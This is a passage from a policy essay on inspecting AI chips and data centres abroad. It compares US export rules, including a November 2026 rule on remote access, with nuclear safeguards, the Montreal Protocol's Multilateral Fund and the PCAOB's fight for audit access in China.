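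Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, makes two criticisms that the quoted passages support. The first is that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, and an owner who knows the date can move chips out before the auditors come. The second is that Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to impose the first requirement. If Commerce picks only location checks, because they cost the buyer least, the law will give inspectors no new access to buildings.

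In July 2026 lawmakers moved to attach this bill and two others on chips to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. China's government called the plan a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed its own version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Negotiators had not yet decided whether to include them in the final bill.

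### Renting instead of buying

A firm that cannot import chips can rent them over the internet from a data centre in another country. American rules allowed this for years. The Bureau decided in 2009 that selling computing power remotely was not an export and repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

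The rule that the Bureau filed on 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later, changes this. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. A data centre that takes on such customers after the sale also needs a licence, and one that already served them must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. Software that recommends products or posts is exempt.

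The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", counted across all the sites an operator runs as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, times the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, and about 760 H100s reach the threshold. At full speed, they would take about five months to perform 10^25 operations.

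In a hall of 20,000 chips, 760 are less than 4 per cent. Counting serial numbers can confirm that the chips are where they should be, but it can't reveal who is using them. To check compliance with this rule, inspectors would have to look at contracts, billing records and the ownership of customers, and a customer could still hide behind a front company. The rule mostly relies on the data centre to investigate its own customers.

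### Five countries and no way off

The same rule contains the licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries, which exempts American-owned companies if exporters report the sales. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

The incentive is odd compared with the nuclear bargain, because the exemption depends on who owns a data centre rather than on whether it accepts inspection. A Malaysian-owned data centre that let American officials count its chips every week would still need a licence, while an American-owned one next door would not. The government presumably exempts American companies because it can punish them at home, but this leaves the Malaysian owner with nothing to gain from inviting inspectors except a better chance of getting a licence.

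The rule's summary says that the Commerce Secretary can add countries, but it gives no test for removing one. *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) points out that the summary also gives no country-by-country evidence for the choice of the five. The Bureau could remove a country by amending the rule, and it is taking comments until 19 January 2027, but a government that wants its country removed can only guess at what would be enough. The money-laundering grey list is much better designed in this respect, because listed countries get itemised plans and visits before removal.

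Malaysia has the most at stake. Investors have put nearly $100 billion into its data centres since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). It had required permits for re-exporting American AI chips since July 2025, and it told data centres to comply with the November rule. Its prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, then accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, as The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reported on 1 December.

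On the same day, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that officials could not enforce the rule because they did not know who had the chips. He asked Washington for the names of the importers, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Malaysia seems unable rather than unwilling to enforce the rule, and the problem is easy to fix because Nvidia and the Commerce Department's licensing staff hold much of the missing information. If Washington hands over the list and Malaysia then raises new objections, the delay will look much more like refusal.

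### When the buyer can go elsewhere

The reward, R, is the value of the goods minus the value of the best alternative the buyer can get without inspection. Suppose a government values a supply of American chips at 100, and the cost of inspection plus the value of the forbidden activity it would give up, C + G, is 30. If we ignore penalties and reciprocity and assume a 0.8 chance that the chips arrive, the acceptance condition requires R to exceed 30 / 0.8, or 37.5. With no other supplier, R is 100 and the government accepts. If it could buy uninspected chips worth 50 to it, R falls to 50 and it still accepts. It refuses once the uninspected chips are worth more than 62.5.

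So in this example, the buyer will switch to rival chips once they are about two thirds as good, and sooner if it objects more strongly to inspection or trusts the supplier less. Buyers have changed suppliers in the nuclear trade too. After India's test, American law stopped fuel for the power station that American companies had built at Tarapur, and France, China and Russia supplied it in turn. Safeguards at Tarapur continued because the new suppliers also wanted them. But when Egypt bought reactors from Russia, Russia asked for less than the first supplier would have.

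China is the obvious second source of AI chips. Huawei announced in September 2025 that it would release a new generation of its Ascend AI chips each year until 2028. Its main constraint is output. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, most of which would stay in China. Huawei's chips also have quality problems, at least for training. By August 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had reportedly failed to train a new model on them and gone back to Nvidia's, keeping Huawei's for running finished models.

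China has exported very few AI chips. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 Huawei AI chips, then withdrew the announcement a day later. That summer Huawei was reportedly offering a few thousand older chips to buyers in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. These offers are a weak alternative to the 35,000 chips that G42 alone is allowed to buy, which explains why supply conditions worked on G42.

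These figures are more than a year old, and chip factories can expand a good deal in a year. What Chinese companies do is more recent evidence. Smugglers took hundreds of thousands of American chips into China in 2024 and 2025, and Washington wrote the November 2026 rule because Chinese firms were still renting American chips abroad. Companies don't pay a smuggler's markup or train their models in another country if chips at home are just as good. But some of the demand could reflect a shortage of Chinese chips rather than their quality, and a shortage can end quickly once new factories open.

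The Chinese government is also willing to accept worse chips for the sake of independence. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case approval of sales of chips like Nvidia's H200 to China, on conditions that included security procedures at the buyer. That month, Chinese customs officers reportedly told importers that the H200 could not enter the country, although Beijing soon let some large companies order it. A buyer that is building its own industry values the goods less than their performance suggests, and it sees the supplier's conditions as a reason to build faster.

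Strict conditions can therefore reduce the reward they depend on. Suppliers can slow this by asking only for checks with a low C, such as chip counts, so that buyers leave only for a very good alternative. They can also bring in the other suppliers, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group did when the Soviet Union joined the first talks in 1975. That worked because the Soviet Union also did not want its customers to get nuclear weapons. China has no such reason to help keep American chips from Chinese firms, but it might have one to help keep the most dangerous training runs out of third countries.

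### Inspectors who work for the seller

In the nuclear bargain, a third party, the IAEA, inspects the buyer. For AI chips, the American government itself grants access, writes the conditions, sends the inspectors and decides who has passed. Host countries have good reason to object, because the inspectors' findings go to a government that competes with their companies and may spy on them, and there is no neutral body to appeal to.

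The seller also has reasons to overlook violations. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, is under investigation on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and in June 2025 its agents and Singapore's police made on-site checks and interviewed a Chinese businesswoman who had led the company. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the same month. In November 2026 the Treasury Secretary complained that Commerce had been late to restrict the company's purchases, and President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary might have held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned that month after scrutiny of his ties to the same businesswoman. Inspectors gained access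 in this case, but there was no one independent of the chip trade and trade diplomacy to act on what they found.

The new rule slightly separated the two, though one government still makes the decisions. The rule was drafted outside the Commerce Department, "at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

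The best reply to the hosts' objection is that an international body can later take over a seller's checks, as the IAEA did with nuclear reactors. American officials ran their own checks on the first reactors that the United States exported. Washington began handing those checks to the IAEA in the early 1960s, once the agency could do the work, and Japan was among the first buyers to switch. If exporters had waited for a trusted international body, the first reactors would have been exported without checks, as happened when Canada supplied India. A seller also starts with things that a new agency would take years to acquire, including the sales records that Malaysia is now asking for and the power to stop the next shipment.

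In Cambodia, the ILO's monitors reported what they saw, and the United States decided on the bonus. A chip-exporting country could separate inspection from licensing sooner in the same way, by accepting chip counts from an outside body that both governments approve while keeping control of its licences. The host would then show its data halls to people who don't work for its competitor. The exporter would lose some control over the visits but would gain reports that other countries believed.

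This would answer much of the objection from a country like Malaysia or the Emirates. But inspections required as a condition of chip sales would not cover sites in the seller's own country, and a large part of the world's AI compute is in the United States. The nuclear treaty has the same imbalance, and Brazil and Egypt still cite different forms of it when they refuse the Additional Protocol.

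## Paying for the capacity to be inspected

Malaysia's officials could not enforce the American chip rule because they did not know who had the chips. Offering them more chips or making harsher threats would not have given them that information. A government with no chip register, no law on access and no trained staff cannot host inspectors, even if it is willing. Other governments can pay for these things, a practice called capacity building.

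Help also lowers part of C, the cost of access, because hosts have to find records, draft a law and free staff to escort inspectors. It does not reduce the rest of C, the risk that inspectors carry away secrets. More slowly, help builds support for the agreement inside the government. Once a ministry has an office for dealing with inspectors, its staff know their foreign counterparts and depend on the agreement for their jobs, so they will argue for it when other departments lose interest. The managerial school relies heavily on both effects, which have been tried longest under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on gases that destroy the ozone layer.

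### What India and China were paid to join

The Montreal Protocol's first targets were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and insulating foam. India and China used little per person, but both expected to put refrigerators in hundreds of millions of homes, and neither would join unless someone covered the cost of the substitutes. In 1990 the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more if other developing countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

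The fund pays the difference between what a country spends to comply with the treaty and what it would have spent anyway. Fourteen governments run it, seven developing and seven industrial, and neither group can outvote the other. By June 2026 they had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries, worth about $4.5 billion, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. Countries that use only small amounts of the gases received about $350 million, against $3.7 billion for the others, because most of the money went on converting or closing factories. The factory money compensated states for the activity they gave up, which is G in the acceptance condition. The offices, training and record-keeping that make a country inspectable cost far less.

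Paying people to stop something can encourage them to start it. Under the Kyoto climate treaty, some chemical plants seem to have made more of a refrigerant so that they could earn credits for destroying its waste gas. The fund guards against this in its rules on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the climate-warming gases that replaced CFCs. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025) states that factory capacity qualifies only if it existed by a fixed date, 2020 or 2024 depending on the country. A fund that compensated AI companies for cancelled training runs would need a similar rule, but it would be harder to write because a company can plan a run much faster than it can build a factory.

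### The trade ban behind the fund

Besides offering money, the members restricted trade with countries outside the treaty. They stopped importing CFCs from those countries in 1990 and stopped exporting CFCs to them in 1993. They also banned imports of those countries' refrigerators, air conditioners and other goods containing the gases. A country that stayed out would lose its main suppliers and its customers. South Korea, which exported such goods, joined in 1992, and every member of the United Nations has now joined.

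The ban exempted any non-member that reported its figures as members did and that the members found to be keeping to the limits. Access to the market therefore depended on evidence of compliance, which countries usually provided by joining.

The fund and the ban arrived within a few years of each other, so it is hard to say how much each achieved. The Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added HFCs to the treaty, offers a partial test because its own trade ban does not begin until 2033. The treaty's administrative office, the Ozone Secretariat, reports in *Kigali Amendment* (2026) that almost all members have met their first targets and that the fund has approved $174.5 million for plans in 91 countries. This suggests that help can do a good deal without the ban. But the first target for most developing countries was only a freeze, and the hard cuts are still to come.

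Donor contributions can also fall. The fund's budget for 2024–2026 was $965 million, of which about $526 million was new contributions, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1*. For 2027–2029, the treaty's expert panel estimated a need of between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported during the Kigali talks. The members settled on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new. The Ozone Secretariat calls the package adequate, and the fund did have a lot of unspent money to carry over. Still, if the budget can fall by more than a quarter from one period to the next, a government deciding whether to rely on such help would have to lower q, the chance that the reward arrives.

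### An ozone office in every capital

The fund pays for national ozone units, small government offices that keep the country's figures on the gases and run its projects. It also pays for customs training and for equipment that identifies unlabelled refrigerants. None of this is expensive. A country that uses little HFC can get between $135,000 and $360,000 for its first plan. In return, it has to promise a 10 per cent cut without asking for more money, and report how it used each instalment when it requests the next. UNEP, the United Nations environment agency, budgeted $11.2 million in 2025 to help governments comply, or roughly $78,000 for each of the 144 countries with projects. The fund also paid to get one ozone unit working again after a fire destroyed its building.

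The slower effect depends on the kind of official these offices have produced. Seychelles, a small island state, sent its national ozone officer to the July 2026 meeting of the treaty's compliance committee in Bangkok, according to Seychelles Nation's *Montreal Protocol meetings in Thailand* (2026). Few governments of that size employ anyone to follow a treaty so closely.

In the treaty's early years, many developing countries filed incomplete figures or none. The members concluded that most of these countries lacked the staff and knowledge to report, and set up a procedure on that basis. The country itself, another member or the Secretariat can bring a problem to the ten-member compliance committee. The committee asks what went wrong, arranges help and agrees a plan with dates. If that fails, the members can issue a caution and finally suspend the country's rights under the treaty, including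 its access to the fund.

In 1994 the members decided that a developing country that had received money for its ozone office but failed to report its starting figures within a year could lose its developing-country status under the treaty, and with it the fund's money. Cases still come up every year. In November 2025 the members adopted nine decisions that the committee had proposed, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), and the fund wrote to six countries that were late with another set of figures.

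That second set goes to the fund, whose staff compare it with what the country told the treaty's Secretariat. Both sets come from the same government, so the comparison is better at catching mistakes than lies.

Crossen (2003), in *Multilateral Environmental Agreements and the Compliance Continuum*, describes a study of five environmental treaties, including the Montreal Protocol. The study found that states complied with them at least as well as people and firms comply with domestic law in the United States, or governments with European Union law. Crossen gives the same explanation as Downs and colleagues, that such treaties mostly require what states would do anyway. That explanation applies less to reporting, because few poor countries would have counted their refrigerant imports every year if nobody had asked and paid them to.

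### Russia falls behind

The treaty classed Russia as an industrial country, so Russia had to end production of CFCs by January 1996 and pay into the fund. After the Soviet economy collapsed, it fell behind on both. In 1995 the Russian government told the other members that it would miss the deadline, and asked for more time and for money.

The committee treated this as a country reporting its own difficulty. It backed aid on condition that Russia supplied full figures and a plan, and it recommended limiting Russian exports of the gases to other former Soviet states. Russia objected to the limit, but the members adopted it. Russia could not draw on the Multilateral Fund, so the money came from the Global Environment Facility, a separate fund for environmental projects, which paid only after signs that the committee was satisfied. In 1998 donor governments added about $19 million to close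 the factories that still made the gases. Production stopped in December 2000, almost five years late. By then smugglers had taken large quantities of Russian CFCs to the United States and western Europe.

This was an easy case for the helpers because Russia had disclosed its own breach, so they did not have to work out whether it was cheating. They only had to check whether it was using the money as agreed, and they could stop paying if it wasn't.

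### The gas that nobody reported

CFC-11, used mainly in foam, was the opposite case. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and colleagues showed that the amount in the air was falling much more slowly than expected. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, after 2012, and the evidence pointed to eastern Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a London campaign group, then asked Chinese foam makers what they used. Eighteen companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

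A year later Matt Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues traced the gas using stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. Eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes more a year than before 2013, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The stations could not detect the rest, because much of the world has no instruments downwind.

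The fund had agreed in 1999 to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories, and in 2007 China had declared that production had ended. Auditors had checked the factories on the list, but the new gas apparently came from small workshops that, much like Iraq's undeclared nuclear sites, were not on any list.

Chinese officials at first doubted that foam makers could account for so much gas. They then inspected more than a thousand companies, destroyed illegal production sites, set up six testing laboratories and began planning their own air-monitoring network. A court in Zhejiang province convicted a foam company in 2020. By 2021 two teams of scientists had found that global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and that emissions from eastern China had returned to roughly their earlier level.

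The years of help probably sped up the response, since China already had the laws, the ozone officials and a habit of answering the fund's questions. But it was scientists who uncovered the breach, using instruments in other countries, which they could use without China's consent. AI compute has no close equivalent, because a training run gives off nothing that a neighbouring country can sample, and satellite images can show a large data centre but not what it computes. A fund for chip registers would therefore need independent figures to check the registers against, such as chipmakers' sales records or electricity data.

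The ozone treaty's members have been slow to pay for independent monitoring. In 2026 the Multilateral Fund set aside $9.25 million for three trial projects in regional air monitoring, plus $1.8 million to keep three existing stations running. That November the members discussed governance, data sharing and liability for new stations, but failed to agree on arrangements for the host countries. Reported emissions of HFC-23, the waste gas that earned the Kyoto credits, also still differ from measured emissions. The research institute IISD described such discrepancies as among the more contentious matters at the 2025 meeting. In their 2026 decision, the members encouraged voluntary sharing of measurements and asked the scientists for more analysis.

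### Small states in the weapons treaties

Most states have very little nuclear material, and under a standard exemption from the 1970s they did not have to send the IAEA an inventory or accept routine inspections. In 2005 the agency decided this was a weakness and offered a new text that requires both. Most of the hundred or so states with the exemption have since accepted the new text, but this took up to twenty years. Few of them had anything to hide, and many had no official who dealt with nuclear matters.

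In 2020 the agency began sending equipment, software and trainers to the nuclear accounting offices of seven states, including Guatemala, Rwanda, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia gave up its exemption at the end of 2024. The help may have made that easier, but the country was also preparing to fuel its first research reactor, which would have ended the exemption anyway. It still has no Additional Protocol, so the help has not persuaded it to accept the most intrusive visits.

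Chemical weapons inspectors faced the same problem. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member to pass laws against the weapons and to name a national office that deals with the treaty's inspectorate. In 2003 only about a third of members had laws covering all the main points. The inspectorate offered model laws and visits from legal advisers, and about twenty years later the share had risen to around three fifths. Members faced little consequence for being late, and progress was slow even though the laws cost little and put no one's secrets at risk. The ozone fund got faster results on a comparable task, partly because it could withhold the next payment.

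### What a chip-hosting country would need

A chip register comes first, because every other check starts from it. It would record each chip's serial number, owner and building, and any sale or move. The cheapest help would be the list of importers that Malaysia has asked Washington for. The country then needs a law that makes owners report changes and lets inspectors in.

Customs staff would check servers against the register at the border. Scanning a server's sticker isn't enough, because smugglers can copy stickers, as they allegedly did in the Super Micro case. Customs could also have a test bench, similar in purpose to the fund's refrigerant testers, where an officer switches on a sampled server and checks whether its chips can prove their identity with their secret keys. Staff would need a few weeks' training and a list of which machines to pull aside.

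Some inspections also need a secure room with no wireless connection, where both sides can seal the equipment and the host can search whatever leaves. Inspectors need such a room to examine a chip for tampering or to run any check that uses the host's own files, but not to count chips. Several data centres could share a room so that small operators wouldn't have to pay for their own.

Finally, the country needs someone to run the register, escorts who know what inspectors may see, and a lawyer to settle disputes on the day of a visit. If an office with ten staff and some equipment cost $1 million a year, forty host countries would need $40 million a year, a third of the new money that donors have promised the ozone fund annually for 2027–2029. This figure is illustrative, but the real cost would have to be many times higher before money became the main obstacle.

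Time is a bigger problem. The ozone offices took years to develop, while a large training run lasts months. Chips also change quickly, so a compute fund would have to retrain customs officers with nearly every new generation of hardware. Similarly, the executive committee pays some factories a second time when the gas it paid them to adopt comes under control.

### Inspectors' pay

An international inspectorate would also have to compete for staff with the companies it inspects. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Uppsala University, 2026) puts the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million, which is between nearly four and more than thirty times as much. Arms control has never faced this problem, because few private employers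 want to hire experts on nerve gas.

The chemical weapons inspectorate has about 100 inspectors and makes them leave after seven years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that this drains it of experience. In AI inspection, some turnover would be healthy because a specialist's knowledge of chips goes out of date within a few years. But an inspector who expects a job offer from an inspected company has a reason to be lenient with it. Barring inspectors from taking such jobs for two years after they leave would protect the inspections but make recruitment even harder.

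Most of the work doesn't need star engineers, however. People who can count chips, read shipping records and spot a broken seal are available at ordinary inspectors' pay. If 80 of 100 inspectors did that work at about $105,000 each and 20 specialists earned $1 million each, the payroll would be about $28 million a year. Paying all 100 at the specialists' rate would cost $100 million. The governments funding the inspectorate could afford either, though a United Nations-style body would struggle to justify a tenfold difference in pay between colleagues. Companies or universities could lend specialists instead, but hosts would object to a competitor's employee in their server hall.

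Cameras and sensors reduce the number of inspectors needed. Across 33 arms control treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that international inspectors use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other. The researchers propose a network for AI that would draw on power-grid data, chip export records and patterns of cloud use, with visits when something looks wrong. Much of that data would have to come from the host country's utilities and customs service, so the scheme depends on capacity that many hosts lack.

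The pay gap also hurts the host country. A small country may train a chip registrar for a year and then lose them to a local data centre. The ozone treaty rarely had this problem. A compute fund might have to top up national officials' salaries, which donors usually dislike because the payments have no natural end.

### Willing hosts and unwilling ones

Countries that import chips or host foreign-owned data centres are the best candidates for this kind of help. Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil want the investment, have little forbidden training of their own to protect, and could admit a chip count without exposing national secrets. For them G is close to zero and the work makes up much of C. A count could still reveal some of the tenants' secrets, but only a few, and the tenants are mostly foreign companies.

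*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that states could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their oversight of advanced AI, a rule similar to the ozone treaty's trade ban. The plan would begin with a register of chips and random audits. Without a fund to help countries build oversight systems, the rule would shut out those least able to build one, even if they were willing. With a fund, a government that still failed certification would look unwilling rather than unable. Paying in instalments, each after a random count of chips, would also limit how long a government could take the money and stall.

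Offers of help are a much weaker incentive in the Gulf. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia can buy their own scanners and hire their own experts, so a grant gives them no reason to accept inspection, though training and agreed procedures may still save them time.

Paying for the capacity to be inspected doesn't help when a rich state refuses by choice. The United States and China already have the laboratories, customs services and engineers to host any inspection of AI compute. If they keep inspectors out, they do so because they fear what inspections would expose or want to go on training, and a grant would have to outweigh both motives. The ozone fund took in about $5 billion between 1991 and May 2025. Investors have put almost twenty times as much into Malaysia's data centres since 2021, and the most advanced AI is worth more to the United States and China than data centres are to Malaysia.

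## Closing markets to firms whose governments block inspectors

China could have hosted American audit inspectors all along, but it kept them out for more than a decade. It admitted them in 2022, after the US Congress threatened to bar Chinese companies from American stock exchanges. This is the clearest case of China admitting foreign inspectors it had long refused, and Congress directed the threat at companies rather than at the government that had kept the inspectors out.

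### Files that Beijing called secret

A company that sells shares to the public publishes accounts, and an outside accounting firm, its auditor, checks them. The auditor keeps a file of what it looked at, called the work papers, which may include contracts, bank confirmations and interview notes. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect auditors. Its staff choose some audits, read the files and question the people who did the work. They assess the auditor's work and do not redo the company's accounts.

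Foreign auditors whose clients' shares trade in the United States come under the same law. They have to register with the PCAOB, and the law treats registration as consent to inspection. The Chinese auditors had therefore consented without their government's agreement. They told American regulators that handing over files could break China's laws on state secrets and archives, and that the authorities might dissolve their firms and jail their managers.

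An audit file on an oil company or a telephone network may contain information a government wants to keep from a rival. Chinese officials also objected to inspection by any foreign agency, according to The Accountant's *The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*. In *The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable (HFCA) Act*, the law professors Fried and Groswald Ozery (2024) suspect another motive, that powerful businesspeople and officials did not want Americans reading about payments between them. An American official called the national-security claim "questionable at best" in a speech that the Chinese web portal NetEase reposted.

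Other countries also had laws that obstructed inspections. Skadden's *SEC Approves PCAOB Rule Establishing Framework for Determinations* (2021) lists bank secrecy laws, data protection laws and "gatekeeper" laws, which let an auditor release its files only through its own country's regulator. The PCAOB negotiated access one country at a time. After Belgium signed an agreement in April 2021, only mainland China and Hong Kong still blocked inspections.

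### Ten years of asking

Since 2000, hundreds of Chinese firms had reached American investors by merging with shell companies, which let them avoid advance scrutiny by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. The dispute became urgent when many of these firms turned out to be frauds. In 2011 and 2012, more than 50 Chinese firms were delisted or had trading in their shares halted.

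The SEC asked the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks for their files, and they refused. An SEC judge ruled that the refusal broke American law. China's securities regulator then allowed the files to be handed over, and in 2015 the firms settled for $500,000 each. The SEC could have barred companies from using the firms, but that would have left many large companies without an auditor. According to Fried and Groswald Ozery, China's state media reportedly boasted that the firms were "too big to ban".

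Meanwhile the two sides tried the remedies that the managerial school recommends. To build trust, they discussed letting each side observe the other's inspectors at work. In 2013 they signed a memorandum on sharing documents, but only as far as domestic law allowed, and the PCAOB later complained that it got too little help, too slowly. According to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations*, Chinese authorities still insisted in 2021 on reviewing the files before the inspectors saw them.

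### A ban with a date

The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law in December 2020, can ban trading in the shares of companies from any country that blocks inspectors. At least once a year, the PCAOB decides whether a foreign authority is preventing it from fully inspecting auditors. If so, the SEC identifies the companies that use those auditors, and they must disclose any ties to their government and to the Chinese Communist Party. If the SEC identifies a company for two consecutive years, it must ban trading in the company's shares, both on exchanges and over the counter. Lawyers call such a ban "delisting". The original period was three years, but Congress shortened it in December 2022.

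The word "must" is important because the Act took away most of the SEC's choice about whether to impose a penalty. In 2015 the SEC chose not to use a severe penalty it had available, so a Chinese official could reasonably have put s, the chance that a penalty follows refusal, near zero. The PCAOB's board still has to judge whether access is complete, but after that the deadlines apply automatically.

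In December 2021 the PCAOB (2021) made its first finding of no access, covering all the registered auditors based in mainland China and Hong Kong. In the 13 months to September 2021, 15 of them had signed reports for 191 companies worth about $1.9 trillion. The SEC began naming companies in March 2022, and Chinese shares in New York fell steeply, though Covid lockdowns and the war in Ukraine were also worrying investors. On 16 March Liu He, China's vice-premier for the economy, publicly backed overseas share listings and reported progress in the talks, and prices jumped. In April China's securities regulator proposed dropping a rule that its own officials should lead on-site inspections of companies listed abroad, and it began handing over files for investigations the PCAOB had opened in March.

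The two sides signed a protocol on 26 August 2022. Jaime Lizárraga, then an SEC commissioner, said in his *Statement on PCAOB's Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms in China* (2022) that access had taken "more than 15 years and an act of Congress", and warned that any later refusal would restart the clock. The threat probably accounts for most of China's movement, which came within weeks of the first companies being named, after a decade of talks had produced almost nothing. But China also needed foreign capital in 2022 and might have made some concession anyway.

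### How the companies' interests reached Beijing

Such a threat is supposed to make firms press their government to let inspectors in. There is little direct evidence that Chinese companies did so, though any such lobbying would have happened in private. The total value of Chinese companies on American exchanges fell from $2.2 trillion in late 2020 to $776 billion in September 2022, partly because of Beijing's own crackdown on technology companies. Their share prices were public, and Liu's statement suggests that senior officials were watching them.

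Chinese firms are also in a weak position to argue with their government. Fried and Groswald Ozery point out that the Act made them more dependent on the state, because they or their auditors needed official permission to release anything. Their best advocate was probably the China Securities Regulatory Commission, which had its own reasons to keep overseas markets open but had to work around other agencies. One of these, the Cyberspace Administration of China, controls transfers of data abroad and ranks higher in the party hierarchy.

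### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

The protocol is secret, but the PCAOB (2022) said it met three conditions: inspectors alone choose which auditors and audits to examine, they see complete, unredacted files, and they may question anyone who worked on the audits. More than 30 PCAOB staff then tested the protocol in Hong Kong between September and November 2022. They examined eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen on the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong, and deliberately included kinds of audit whose inspection China had blocked before. They also requested copies of documents at two points to see whether China would release them on time.

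About ten Chinese officials joined the U.S. inspectors in Hong Kong, according to *China sends regulators to Hong Kong to assist U.S. audit inspection* (Xie, Zhu and Li, 2022). The Americans stressed that they alone chose what to inspect, while the Chinese regulator stressed its part in arranging interviews and testimony. Both descriptions could be accurate, and their vagueness let each government report a success at home.

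On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB declared that it had complete access and withdrew its 2021 finding. Rappler (2023) reported that this kept roughly 200 companies from possible expulsion.

The PCAOB's inspectors then found serious deficiencies, meaning that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion, in all four KPMG Huazhen audits they reviewed and three of the four by PwC. The PCAOB said such rates were typical of first inspections anywhere. In November 2023 the PCAOB (2023) fined three China-based firms and four people a total of $7.9 million. Two of the cases concerned cheating in training exams by hundreds of people at PwC's Chinese and Hong Kong firms, and *Chair Williams Statement on the PCAOB's Enforcement Orders Against China-Based Firms* traces both directly to the 2022 inspections. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day*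 (2025) reports that in July 2025 the board struck off a small Hong Kong auditor over its work for the coffee chain Luckin and two other companies. American export officers in China have a much weaker record of acting on what their end-use checks find.

The access has lasted. In October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China and watched his staff conduct inspections in Shanghai, the first such visit by a head of the board, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). The threat has helped maintain access because a Chinese company listed in New York depends on its government's cooperation every year, whereas the reward of coming off a trade blacklist runs out.

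### The companies that left

Thirteen companies controlled by China's central government were listed on American exchanges when the Act passed, and all have since left. Four left because of a separate American ban on investing in firms with military links, and a railway company left voluntarily. The power company Huaneng followed in July 2022. On 12 August, two weeks before the protocol, five more announced that they would leave, including the oil companies PetroChina and Sinopec and the insurer China Life. The last two, both airlines, left in early 2023.

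The timing in August was probably not a coincidence. China may have accepted complete access because the most sensitive files were about to fall outside its scope. The inspectors can partly answer this suspicion, since the eight audits they chose in 2022 included large state-owned companies. They inspect past audits, so a company cannot remove last year's file by leaving this year. But its future audits fall outside their reach, so in the long run the departures substantially lowered C, the cost of access.

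Leaving an exchange is easy for a company that already trades elsewhere. The state-owned firms had shares in Hong Kong or on the mainland, and Alibaba, Baidu and a few other large technology companies had second listings in Hong Kong. Most of the rest could not list there, because Hong Kong required a market value of at least HK$10 billion, about $1.3 billion. More than 215 of the 262 Chinese companies in New York in September 2022 fell below that, so the threat of delisting was strongest against the firms that mattered least to Beijing.

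Companies have also stayed in US markets by moving their audits outside China. In a September 2025 speech, PCAOB's *Financial Statement Auditors*, the board's acting chair George Botic said that about 70 mainland companies had sold shares in the United States for the first time that year, most of them with auditors based outside China. China never blocked inspections of those auditors, but somebody still has to check the books in China. That December the PCAOB punished an American firm for failing to supervise an unregistered Chinese one. In February 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, told senators that the PCAOB's new members would examine whether access was really robust. *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) described the planned review as a response to suspicions that China was gaming the deal.

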